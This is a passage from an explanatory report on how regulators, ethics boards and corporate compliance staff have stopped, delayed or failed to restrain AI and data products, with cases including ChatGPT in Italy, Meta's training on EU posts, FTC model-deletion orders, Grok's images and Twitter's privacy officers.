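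Nine members of Axon's ethics board had already resigned in protest when the Edmonton trial began, and a protest like that is hard to repeat. Leaders determined to pursue a project can wait until the critics have left and the press has lost interest, then restart it under another name or call it research. A law would still apply after its supporters had changed jobs. Ryan Calo, a law professor and one of the nine, similarly told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop".

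### Quiet influence and quiet defeats

Case histories exaggerate how often ethics reviewers fail, because the press reports disputes but not products that companies quietly drop after a review. Bloomberg and the New York Times heard about Bard from people who were unhappy with the decision to release it. Employees who thought the review had gone well had less reason to call a reporter, although Bloomberg quoted some who believed that Google had done enough safety checks.

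The public record may also understate how often reviewers are overruled. Members of Axon's ethics board could explain themselves because the company had already announced the drone, but most reviewers who lose an argument are still bound by confidentiality and want to keep their jobs, so their defeats stay as private as their successes. The known cases are good evidence that leaders can overrule, bypass or dissolve an advisory group, but they don't show how often leaders do so.

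The public may learn about even a board's successful advice only when its relationship with the company breaks down. The nine members who resigned from Axon's ethics board listed their successes in their resignation letter.

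## AI products that regulators stopped or delayed

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Within two days Italians could no longer use ChatGPT. The Garante had no staff inside OpenAI and had not seen the chatbot before its public release. That same month, Google's own reviewers objected to Bard but could not stop its release, although they knew far more about Bard than the Garante knew about ChatGPT.

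Regulators have since stopped or delayed several other AI products, including a few that company leaders badly wanted. Many of these halts were short, and some cost the company very little.

### What regulators can order

The Garante (2023) relied on a power in the GDPR "to impose a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". Such an order restricts data processing rather than the product itself, but a chatbot cannot run without processing what its users type. A company that ignores the order risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023). The Garante also cited a statute that makes it an offence to disobey the order.

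Every EU country has an authority with this power, but the regulator in the country where a company has its European base leads cross-border cases. Lawyers call this the one-stop shop. Most of the big American technology companies have their European base in Ireland, so they deal mainly with Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Another country's authority can still act alone in an urgent case, for up to three months. OpenAI had no base in the EU when ChatGPT appeared, so any national authority could act against it.

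The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mostly on a statute that prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". It usually has to show that a company misled people, or caused them substantial harm that they could not reasonably avoid. Most companies it accuses settle by accepting a consent order. Since 2019, some of these orders have required companies to delete models as well as data, a remedy known as algorithmic disgorgement. A trained model works without its training data, so a company that deleted only the data would keep most of what it had gained. Mintz (2024) traces the remedy to the case of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had illegally collected Facebook users' data.

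The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI. If a national authority finds that an AI system is risky and breaks the rules, it can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system, normally within 15 working days. For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the European Commission can request under Article 93 that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a developer that refuses.

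Companies do not have to submit ordinary chatbots to any of these regulators before launch. The regulators depend on complaints, news reports and what companies choose to tell them, so they often learn about a product later than an ethics team would.

### The AI Act's timetable and fines

At the end of 2026, the AI Act applies only in part. A law amending it that year, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems and added new bans. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

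| Rules | Apply from | Maximum fine (for large companies, the higher figure) |
|---|---|---|
| Original prohibitions, such as inferring emotions at work | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| New prohibitions on sexual deepfakes and AI-made child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
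| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 | €15 million or 3% |

The high-risk rules are late partly because the technical standards are late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendments are more cosmetic than real and mainly gave Brussels more time.

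The delay matters for products like the hypothetical interview software. Its emotion-reading feature is already illegal in the EU, but a tool that ranks applicants by their CVs will not face the high-risk rules until December 2027. Even then, the rules will probably add work to such a project rather than end it. The Commission estimates that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*), and few companies would cancel a profitable product to save that much.

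European regulators relied on privacy law in all the best-known cases where they stopped or delayed an AI product between 2023 and 2025. The AI Act's prohibitions may also have stopped products, but a company that drops an emotion-recognition tool on legal advice has no reason to announce it.

### ChatGPT's four weeks out of Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted ten days after a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. It also objected that OpenAI seemed to have no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, and had not informed the people concerned. Its other objections were that ChatGPT gave false information about some of those people and did not check users' ages.

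OpenAI had 20 days to report on its response, according to IRIS Legal Observations, but it blocked Italian users almost immediately. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government (The Decoder, 2023). On 11 April the Italian regulator, the Garante, set its conditions for lifting the ban, most of them due by 30 April (Garante, *ChatGPT*, 2023). OpenAI explained its use of data more fully, gave people a way to object to the use of their data for training, and added an age check. The Garante lifted the ban on 28 April (ANSA, *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT*, 2023).

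Some of these changes also benefited people outside Italy, but they did not alter the model. OpenAI restored a chatbot trained on the disputed data four weeks after the Garante had questioned whether the company was entitled to train on that data at all.

In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. A court in Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), the court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal and did not decide whether the company had broken privacy law. It held that Ireland's data protection authority had become OpenAI's lead regulator in February 2024, so the Garante no longer had the authority to impose the fine. OpenAI had created its Irish subsidiary four days after the fault in ChatGPT, but the court made no finding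 about the reason for the timing.

Italy's ban on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek has lasted far longer than its ban on ChatGPT. The Garante imposed it in January 2025, after the companies behind DeepSeek told the regulator that European law did not apply to them. The ban was still in force in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Both chatbots faced serious objections about their use of personal data. The clearest difference is that OpenAI cooperated, which suggests a company can usually shorten a ban by negotiating.

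### Bard, Meta and X in Dublin

Ireland's Data Protection Commission got companies to halt AI products three times without imposing a ban itself. The first time was in June 2023, when Google told the regulator that it planned to launch its chatbot Bard in the EU that week. The regulator answered that it had not seen an assessment of the risks to people's data, and Google delayed the launch by about a month.

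In 2024 Meta planned to train its language models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in Europe. After talks with the Irish regulator, Meta agreed in June to pause the plan before training began. During the pause, the regulator asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, for a formal opinion on AI training. The board's opinion, issued in December 2024, was the first Europe-wide framework on the subject.

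Meta began training in May 2025, nearly a year late. By then it had improved its notices and objection form, and added measures to remove identifying details and filter the model's output. The Cross-Border Data Forum writes that these conditions "bore little resemblance" to the original plan. That fairly describes the safeguards, but Meta kept the feature that privacy campaigners disliked most, which was using people's posts unless they objected instead of asking for their consent first.

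X had already begun training Grok on Europeans' public posts when the Irish data protection authority made an urgent application to the High Court in August 2024 to stop it. No lead regulator had used such powers in an AI case before. X agreed within days to suspend the processing, and in September it made that commitment permanent.

The permanent undertaking covered only posts that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024. In April 2025 the regulator opened an inquiry into the use of Europeans' posts to train Grok, which suggests that the practice continued after the undertaking.

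Timing may explain some of the difference between Meta and X. Meta could change its plans before it had spent anything on training with the posts, while X would have had to undo work. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that any reviewer who steps in after work has begun will face this difficulty. The Irish regulator overcame it by going to court, which an ethics board usually cannot do.

### American orders to delete models

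Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app, and used its customers' photos to develop face recognition. In January 2021, the FTC accused it of misleading people about this and of keeping the photos of users who had closed their accounts. In the settlement, Everalbum agreed to delete those photos and, within 90 days, the models it had built from users' photos.

This order went further than anything the European regulators did to OpenAI, Google or Meta, because it required Everalbum to destroy the technology itself. But Everalbum was a small company that had already closed the app in August 2020, according to JD Supra. It continued operating under a new name, Paravision.

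The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The system produced thousands of false matches, according to the FTC. These were more common in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas, and they led employees to follow innocent customers, search them or call the police. Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it. In December 2023 the company accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance, and agreed to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them.

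Chain Store Age reported that Rite Aid said it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier, before the FTC began to investigate. The order therefore did not end the programme, but it prevented Rite Aid from returning to face recognition. That effect was brief, because Rite Aid had closed all its stores by October 2025 (Bacon, 2025, *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*).

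In April 2026 the face recognition company Clarifai said it had deleted 3 million photographs of OkCupid users and the models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). OkCupid, a dating site, had given Clarifai the photographs in 2014. The FTC settled with OkCupid in late March 2026, but the published settlement did not require any deletion. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). The FTC's scrutiny was apparently enough to prompt the deletion, though models built on photographs from 2014 were probably not worth much by then.

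The FTC has also lifted a ban on an AI feature. Rytr sold an AI writing service that could produce customer reviews, and in December 2024 the company accepted an order banning it from offering any such feature. A year later the FTC, under new leadership, set the order aside by a vote of 2–0. Inside Privacy describes this as the agency's first step to carry out President Trump's AI Action Plan, under which the agency was to review old orders that burden AI innovation.

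The reasons in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* are not only political. The original complaint said that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but it did not allege that anyone had published a false one. Andrew Ferguson, who was chairman by the time of the order, had reasonably objected in 2024 that the same reasoning would condemn the makers of pencils and printers. Still, Rytr had accepted the ban, and only the people applying the law had changed, not the law itself.

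### Grok's images

In December 2025, all Grok users gained access to a tool for generating and editing images, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia. People used it to undress others, including children, in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026 and restored access within weeks. SpaceXSI, the company that now runs Grok, says it promptly tightened its protections when people misused the tool. But Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

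The European Commission opened an investigation in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The investigation was still open in early December. Vergnolle found that X had published three annual risk reports, none of which assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". This looks like the symbolic compliance that Edelman described, since X produced the reports the law required but left out the product that needed assessing.

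On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued X, SpaceXSI and related companies under state consumer protection laws (Rankin 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users to a lagging product. If that is true, the sexual images were part of the commercial plan, and an internal objection would have needed very strong backing to succeed.

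The EU's new prohibition took effect nine days later. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains that it covers non-consensual intimate deepfakes and AI-made child abuse material. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced the ones it had. A specific ban is easier to enforce, because a regulator can test whether a tool produces the images instead of arguing about the quality of a risk report, but it will not help much if the regulator then takes a year to act.

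### The cases compared

| Product or project | Legal ground | From objection to halt | Length of halt | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum's face recognition models, 2021 | Deception, under US consumer law | Deletion due within 90 days | Permanent for those models | The company continued under a new name |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | GDPR: legal basis, information, accuracy, age checks | Two days or less | Four weeks | Returned with notices, an opt-out and an age check |
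| Bard in the EU, 2023 | GDPR: no risk assessment supplied | Days | About a month | Launched with more notices and controls |
| Rite Aid's face recognition, 2023 | Unfair practices, under US consumer law | The company had stopped about three years before the order | Five years on paper | All stores closed within two years |
| Meta's training on Europeans' posts, 2024 | GDPR: use of personal data for training | Weeks, before training began | Nearly a year | Went ahead with more safeguards |
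| X's training of Grok, 2024 | GDPR: use of personal data for training | Days after the court application | Permanent for three months' posts | A new inquiry in 2025 |
| Rytr's review writer, 2024 | Unfair and deceptive practices, under US consumer law | Three months from complaint to final order | One year | The FTC cancelled the order |
| DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | GDPR: several breaches, no cooperation | Days | More than a year | Ban still in force in March 2026 |
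| Grok's image tool, 2026 | National blocks, the Digital Services Act, US state laws | Weeks in Indonesia and Malaysia | Weeks | EU inquiry and US lawsuits unresolved |

Regulators moved fastest when they could act on a suspicion and establish the facts later. Italy stopped ChatGPT over apparent breaches, and the Irish regulator delayed Bard over a missing document. An authority that has to prove harm first, as the FTC usually does, tends to act after the product is no longer in use.

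Google had to answer the Irish regulator's questions about Bard satisfactorily before it launched, so uncertainty counted against the product. Ethics staff are in roughly the opposite position, because they often have to prove their case before anyone will restrain a product.

### Products that companies kept out of Europe

Companies also kept some products out of Europe without an order from a regulator. In June 2024 Apple said it would not bring Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, to the EU that year. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that can force the largest platforms to open their systems to rivals, and said that complying could put users' privacy and security at risk. In July Meta told the news site Axios that it would withhold its next models that handle images as well as text, "due to the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Meta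 had also held back its AI assistant when it paused training on Europeans' posts, saying that without them it could offer only a second-rate product.

In cases like these, the company's lawyers estimate how a regulator will interpret the law, and executives decide that a launch is not worth the risk. The products were important, and Europe is a market of about 450 million people. No ethics board or panel whose decisions are public has held back a flagship product from a market that large.

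There is good reason to doubt the companies' explanations, partly because a company that wants a law changed gains from telling customers that the law has kept a new feature from them. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took Apple's announcement as an admission that the features would restrict competition. Apple Intelligence was also not ready for most Europeans, since it launched only in English. The iPhone version reached the EU in spring 2025, in the same update that added French, German, Italian and Spanish.

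The companies' actions are better evidence than their announcements. In the EU, Apple offered the features on Mac computers months before it offered them on iPhones. One would expect this if Apple's legal worry was real, because the EU had placed the iPhone's operating system, but not the Mac's, under the Digital Markets Act's special duties.

Meta's actions fit its explanation less well. It launched its assistant in the EU in March 2025 and said it had not trained the underlying model on EU users' posts, although it had earlier called such training essential to a good product. Meta also planned to release its image-reading models in the United Kingdom, where privacy law is almost the same as in the EU. It may have expected the British regulator to be easier to deal with, or wanted to put pressure on the EU.

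Everalbum is clearer evidence that a law can change a company's behavior without an order from a regulator, because the company had nothing to gain from publicity. It switched on face recognition by default for most users of its app, who could not turn it off, but it let users in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the EU choose whether to use it. According to JD Supra, those were the only places with laws on biometric data at the time. Everalbum's managers presumably held the same ethical views everywhere, but they offered a choice only where they might have been punished for withholding it.

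### Why companies gave way, and how little they sometimes gave up

Fines alone can hardly explain these halts. PPC Land reports that only 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. The privacy group noyb has claimed that Ireland collected just 0.6% of the fines it imposed on big companies, with billions still under appeal. In March 2026, within days of the Rome judgment, a court in Luxembourg annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon. Managers looking only at these figures would conclude that they could usually ignore the regulator.

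OpenAI, Google, Meta and X gave way to regulators before anyone had fined them over the products in question. One reason is that the average chance of punishment is a poor guide to a company's risk once a regulator has singled out its product. Another is that a ban or court order takes effect at once, while a fine may come years later. The cost model should include the loss of a market as well as the fine, and that loss is much more certain.

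The halts also had limited effects on the companies because each applied only in certain places. Google released Bard in Europe a month late but kept it running elsewhere. Meta could train on Americans' posts while it waited. OpenAI lost its Italian users for four weeks but kept its model and its users in other countries. A regional halt gives a company time to adapt its product, so it works well when the product lacks a safeguard but poorly when the product's whole purpose is the problem.

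Deleting a model takes effect everywhere, but the United States is requiring it less often. Under Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC until January 2025, privacy settlements often required companies to delete data and algorithms, including some with General Motors, Weight Watchers and Amazon (Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). Commissioner Mark Meador said in March 2026 that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though he did not rule them out. The OkCupid settlement, published the same day, required no deletion or payment.

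Legal halts can also end sooner than ethical ones. Google's voluntary pledge on weapons lasted more than six years, while the FTC's ban on Rytr's review writer lasted one year. An agency's priorities can change after an election, and the votes of two commissioners were enough to cancel the Rytr order. A statutory ban is harder to remove, and the EU added to its list of banned uses when it amended the AI Act in 2026.

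## How compliance teams work from the inside

Regulators see few AI products before launch. A law usually affects a project only through the people in the company whose job is to apply it, such as privacy officers, security staff and lawyers. Hardly any of them can forbid a launch, although the law protects some from dismissal and some must sign statements that could expose them to punishment.

### The data protection officer

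The GDPR requires many companies to appoint a data protection officer, who advises on privacy law and checks that the company follows it. A company must have one if its core activities involve regularly monitoring people, or handling sensitive data such as health records, on a large scale. A social network would almost certainly need one.

The data protection officer can do most before a project starts. Suppose a company wants to train a model on ten years of job applications to rank new applicants. This is likely to create a high risk to people's rights, so Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment. The company must describe what it will do with the data and why, explain whether it needs all the data, assess the risks to applicants, and set out its safeguards. It must also ask for the officer's advice. The officer might ask why the model needs names and birth dates, or why five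 years of applications would not be enough.

If the risk would remain high even with the safeguards, Article 36 requires the company to consult the regulator before it starts. The regulator has eight weeks to advise and can add six more in a complex case, and time spent waiting for information doesn't count. It can also use its other powers, including a ban. A wait of 14 weeks would disrupt many launch plans, so the officer can tell the product team that better safeguards will save time. However, the company itself judges how much risk remains, and a team in a hurry has a reason to overrate its safeguards.

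The data protection officer cannot refuse a project. Under Article 39 of the GDPR, the officer informs, advises, monitors and cooperates with the regulator, but the company makes the decision. Guidelines that Europe's privacy regulators revised in 2017 recommend that a company write down its reasons when it rejects the officer's advice. The law also discourages companies from giving the officer more power. In a 2023 case about the German chipmaker X-FAB Dresden, the EU's Court of Justice held that officers have a conflict of interest if their other duties include deciding why and how the company processes personal data. A company that wants someone to be able to block a project would do better to give that power to another person.

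In return, the officer gets some independence. Under Article 38, the company may not tell the officer how to carry out these tasks, or dismiss or penalise the officer for performing them. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. The company can still dismiss the officer for other reasons, and an officer who loses the post in a reorganisation would have to argue that the reorganisation was a pretext. German law is stricter and requires a serious reason for dismissal. The Court of Justice accepted that rule in 2022, in a case where the company Leistritz had dismissed its officer because it was outsourcing the work.

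In the cost model, a written warning from the officer raises the expected penalty if the company ignores it. A regulator that investigates can ask for the impact assessment, and the GDPR requires it to consider whether the company broke the law intentionally or through negligence when it sets a fine. An ethics team can write an equally good memo, but a regulator is unlikely to ask for it. The officer's warning matters much less if the company expects no investigation. The maximum fine for failing to carry out an assessment at all is also lower than for most serious breaches, at €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover.

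### The review that the FTC imposed on Facebook

American federal law has no general equivalent of the data protection officer, but a consent order can create a similar role at one company. In 2019 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking an earlier order by misleading users about who could see their data. That July, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept new duties. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) sets out these duties, which also cover WhatsApp and Instagram.

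An order requires Facebook to carry out a privacy review before it introduces any new or modified product, service or practice that involves users' data. The reviewer examines the risks, the safeguards, and whether users receive enough notice and, where necessary, give consent. The order mentions approval, conditional approval and rejection as possible results.

Nothing in the order makes a rejection binding. It refers to the reviewer's "decision or recommendation", and it seems to allow for Facebook launching a rejected product, since it requires records of products that were "ultimately implemented". Such a launch would be risky, because the order also requires Facebook to have a programme that protects users' data, and the rejection would be evidence against the company.

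Riskier products need a longer written report. These include completely new products, products for children, and products that use health, financial or biometric data. The report must describe each safeguard that Facebook knew about but did not adopt, and explain why. A manager can easily dismiss a privacy lawyer's suggestion in a meeting, but may hesitate to write "too expensive" in a document that an outsider will read.

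That outsider is an independent assessor, who examines the whole programme every two years for 20 years and may not rely mainly on managers' claims. The compliance officers send a quarterly report to the assessor and the chief executive, and the FTC can ask for a copy. The order also makes several of these people hard to remove.

| Position | Who approves the appointment | Who can remove the person |
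|---|---|---|
| Compliance officers, including the chief privacy officer for product | A privacy committee of independent directors | The company, if a majority of the committee agrees |
| Outside assessor | The committee and the FTC | The company, if a majority of the committee agrees |
| Directors on the privacy committee | The board, on the recommendation of an independent nominating committee | For good-faith work on the committee, only holders of two-thirds of shareholder votes |
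| Staff who review individual products | The company | The company |

The two-thirds rule was aimed at Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, who holds more than half of the votes but less than two-thirds. He therefore cannot remove a committee member for defending a compliance officer without other shareholders' support. The order gives no such protection to the staff who do most of the reviewing.

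Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must also certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order in all material respects and that Facebook has corrected or disclosed every serious breach they know of. They sign a second certification every year, covering the whole order. They can face personal penalties for signing a false certificate, so they have a reason to ask questions first. But Zuckerberg may rely on his own knowledge, summaries, incident reports and certificates from staff below him. He doesn't have to read the review of a particular product, so he could easily miss a bad decision about one launch.

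### The assessor's findings and a proposed pause

The consulting firm Protiviti, the first assessor, delivered its report in July 2021. Facebook's chief privacy officer for product, Michel Protti, called the order a "watershed moment" that had led to substantial investment, MLex reported. Protiviti agreed that the foundations were in place but found gaps and weaknesses that needed "substantial additional work".

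In May 2023 the FTC proposed a much stronger remedy in its *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*. Under the proposal, Facebook's parent company, Meta, could not release any new or modified product, service or feature until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme fully complied with the order and had no material gaps. Meta also could not use data it collected from under-18s to improve its models and algorithms. The first restriction would have made the assessor a gatekeeper in Kraakman's sense, with control over something Meta needed for every launch. It would also have held up harmless changes along with dangerous ones.

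In *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023), Meta answered that the FTC was ignoring a programme on which Meta would have spent more than $5 billion by the end of the year. Meta also went to court, and an appeals court revived its challenge in May 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision*, 2025). In April 2026 the US government was opposing a renewed attempt by Meta to stop the FTC from reopening the settlement (Yuan and Swift, *US FTC fights Meta’s fresh attempt to stop reopening*, 2026). In November Meta's lawyer told a federal judge that only his court, not the FTC, had jurisdiction over the settlement (Law360, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*). Meta went on launching products during the three and a half years of litigation over the proposal to pause every new product.

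### Software takes over most of Meta's reviews

For several years, Meta's procedure was stricter than the order's wording. Risk assessors had to approve a product or feature before it could reach the company's billions of users, according to NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025), which drew on internal documents. Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an instant decision from an AI, listing the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. The team itself then checks that it has met those requirements. People still review some projects, including ones with new kinds of risk, but the product team decides whether to ask for that review.

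Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people still handled "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. But according to the documents, Meta was also considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Zvika Krieger, who had led Meta's Responsible Innovation team until 2022, said that most engineers are not privacy experts, that the company doesn't mainly judge them on privacy, and that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises. Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy director, however, thought automation could cut duplicated work as long as people checked the results.

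Automation need not weaken every review, since a program applies the same requirements to every small update and a tired reviewer may not. The greater danger is in using a questionnaire to decide which projects a person reviews. It can catch only the risks its designers thought of, and the people who fill it in want to launch. If a team describes a new product as a minor change, a reviewer who would have disagreed may never see it.

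The FTC's order probably allows Meta to remove much of the human approval from its privacy reviews, since it requires a review but not that a person carry it out. Meta had added human approval through its own procedure and could drop it without asking the FTC. The assessor can still criticise the results. Meta also made an exception for the European Union, where its Irish headquarters was to keep control over decisions about products and user data. European regulators had already delayed Meta's AI training, so the company had good reason to be careful there.

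In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Protti, now the company's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, explained the cuts by saying that technology could handle routine work. More than 100 people lost their jobs, and they seem to have worked on the teams that carried out the FTC settlement (Radical Compliance, *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*). Protti himself held one of the posts that the order protected. An officer who is protected from dismissal is free to resist a decision like this, but he may agree with it.

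Outsiders can rarely tell how the new review system treats a controversial product. On 1 October 2025, Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI chatbots to personalise advertising from mid-December. Thirty-six organisations told the FTC in the Center for Digital Democracy's *Call for FTC Oversight, Investigation, and Suspension of Meta’s AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025) that the plan was at odds with the 2020 order. Meta had to review such a change before making it but did not have to publish the review, so the groups could not know whether anyone inside had objected.

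In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for false statements to the public about its data practices, including after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. That is five times what Facebook paid in 2019. A privacy lawyer at Meta who objects to a product's description can now cite this figure, although the order came eight years after the scandal broke.

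### Twitter's staff and its new owner

The best evidence that compliance staff can restrain the most powerful person in a company comes from Twitter. The dispute was about access to users' data rather than an AI product, but the staff faced the same problem as a reviewer who must say no to a chief executive.

Twitter had been under an FTC order since 2011, after the agency accused it of misleading users about how well it protected their information. In May 2022 the FTC accused it of breaking that order, and the company accepted a new one that lasts until 2042. Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022 and soon began laying off staff. They included security workers whose duties covered compliance with the order, according to Fortune (2022).

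Damien Kieran, the chief privacy officer, and Marianne Fogarty, the chief compliance officer, resigned on the night of 9 November. Lea Kissner, the chief information security officer, announced their own departure the next day (Bloomberg Law's *Twitter’s Top Cyber, Privacy Officials Resign From Company* (2022)). Twitter had to send the FTC a compliance report the day after they left. The timing suggests the three did not want to answer for that report under the new owner, though Kissner's farewell message did not mention it.

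That Thursday, a member of Twitter's legal team warned colleagues in an internal note that the company would ask engineers to certify that their own work met the FTC's requirements. The employee wrote that this would put a "huge amount of personal, professional and legal risk onto engineers" and that Musk was not afraid of the consequences of breaking the order, according to The Record's *FTC tracking developments at Twitter with 'deep concern' after CISO resigns* (2022). It is unclear whether Twitter carried out the plan.

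Self-certification would have removed much of the benefit of compliance officers. A chief privacy officer knows the order and can refuse to sign until someone fixes a problem. An engineer certifying her own feature may not know what the order requires, and she wants to release it. If she refuses to sign, her manager can ask a colleague. The company would still have a signed certificate, which makes self-certification attractive to an owner in a hurry.

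The FTC responded publicly that it was watching Twitter with "deep concern". The Wall Street Journal (2023) reported that the agency then sent the company and its lawyers 12 letters about layoffs, the relaunched Twitter Blue subscription and other decisions, and sought to question Musk under oath. House Republicans accused the agency of harassing him.

In December 2022 Musk wanted a group of outside writers to examine Twitter's past decisions about what users could post. He ordered employees to give them "full access to everything", according to a Washington Post report in the Sun Journal. Experienced security employees kept the writers from using internal systems directly. The writers still received documents and published what became known as the Twitter Files, so the staff narrowed the project but did not stop it.

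Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, described the episode in a February 2024 letter to House Republicans. The agency had found that Musk "directed employees to take actions that would have violated the FTC's Order" (MediaPost's *Twitter Staff Defied Musk To Protect Users' Privacy, FTC Says*). It concluded that the security staff had prevented a breach, though its investigation was still open, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Almost Violated FTC Privacy Order Before Twitter Staff Stopped Him* (2024). Khan had an interest in showing that the investigation was necessary, because Republicans had attacked it, but she credited Twitter's employees rather than her own agency with protecting the data.

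A legal duty alone was probably not enough to produce this result. The security staff ran the systems that the writers wanted to use, so Musk depended on them to carry out his instruction. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Musk had the formal authority, but the staff had some of the real authority. They could also point to a specific order from an active regulator, which made their refusal easier to defend than a personal objection to the project. But *Wyden, Colleagues Seek Answers from Twitter on FTC Compliance*, from Senator Wyden's office, notes that Musk later confirmed that more than 80% of the workforce had left since he took over. A company that loses its experienced staff may still be bound by the regulator's order but have no one who knows how to apply it.

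### Influential privacy officers and empty paperwork

Researchers disagree about how much privacy offices achieve. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed nine American chief privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders. The officers described a strategic job with access to senior management. They tried to work out what customers would expect from a product, and they placed privacy staff in business units to influence its design.

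The officers credited some of this influence to the vagueness of American law. The FTC's idea of what was unfair kept developing, so a company could not rely on a fixed list of tasks and needed someone who could predict what the agency would object to next. State laws that forced companies to tell customers about data breaches also helped, because executives dreaded the headlines. In their book *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Bamberger and Mulligan extended the study to four European countries. They found similarly influential officers in Germany, but in France and Spain much more of the work consisted of meeting formal legal requirements.

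For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Ari Waldman interviewed engineers, lawyers and other technology workers, and found that privacy officers' ambitions often had not reached the design teams. Many engineers thought privacy meant notifying users or encrypting data. Privacy staff often saw a product late, if at all.

In *Industry Unbound* (2021), Waldman draws on interviews with scores of technology workers and on internal documents to argue that companies keep even sincere privacy staff from changing much. The staff complete impact assessments, write policies and run training. As in Edelman's account of symbolic compliance, this work gives the company a record to show a regulator, but the product still collects the data it was designed to collect.

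The choice of interviewees explains much of the disagreement. Bamberger and Mulligan spoke to officers with unusually good reputations, who had reason to see their own work as influential. Waldman spoke to people who worked further from the chief privacy officer and could notice when a policy didn't affect their own work. A privacy officer can advise the chief executive every month while some engineers never hear from her. Protiviti found a similar problem at Facebook, where the programme had money and a structure but also serious gaps.

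Bamberger and Mulligan judged a compliance team's success by its resources, status and place in the company's decisions, while Waldman judged it by whether the product changed. Waldman's test is the better way to tell whether a team can stop a project, though a team may be unable to change anything without the features that Bamberger and Mulligan studied.

Vague laws helped the officers in the 2011 study because an active regulator might interpret them against the officers' companies. But in Waldman's account, vague laws let companies decide for themselves that paperwork was enough. Both can happen at the same company in different years, depending on how likely the regulator is to check.

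### When a compliance team stops a project

Product teams usually ask compliance staff how to launch a project lawfully, and most laws allow some version of it. The GDPR, for example, mostly governs how a company may use personal data and rarely forbids a product outright. For the model trained on job applications, a privacy officer will probably suggest using fewer records, telling applicants about the model and adding a human check. These changes can make the product much better, but they would not satisfy someone who thinks software should not rank applicants at all.

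A clear prohibition can stop a project, but often only in its current form. A European compliance officer should refuse to approve the hypothetical interview software, but the product team might come back with a version that infers emotion from the interview transcript, which the AI Act's ban does not cover. The officer might then have to say that this version could be lawful if the company met the Act's other rules.

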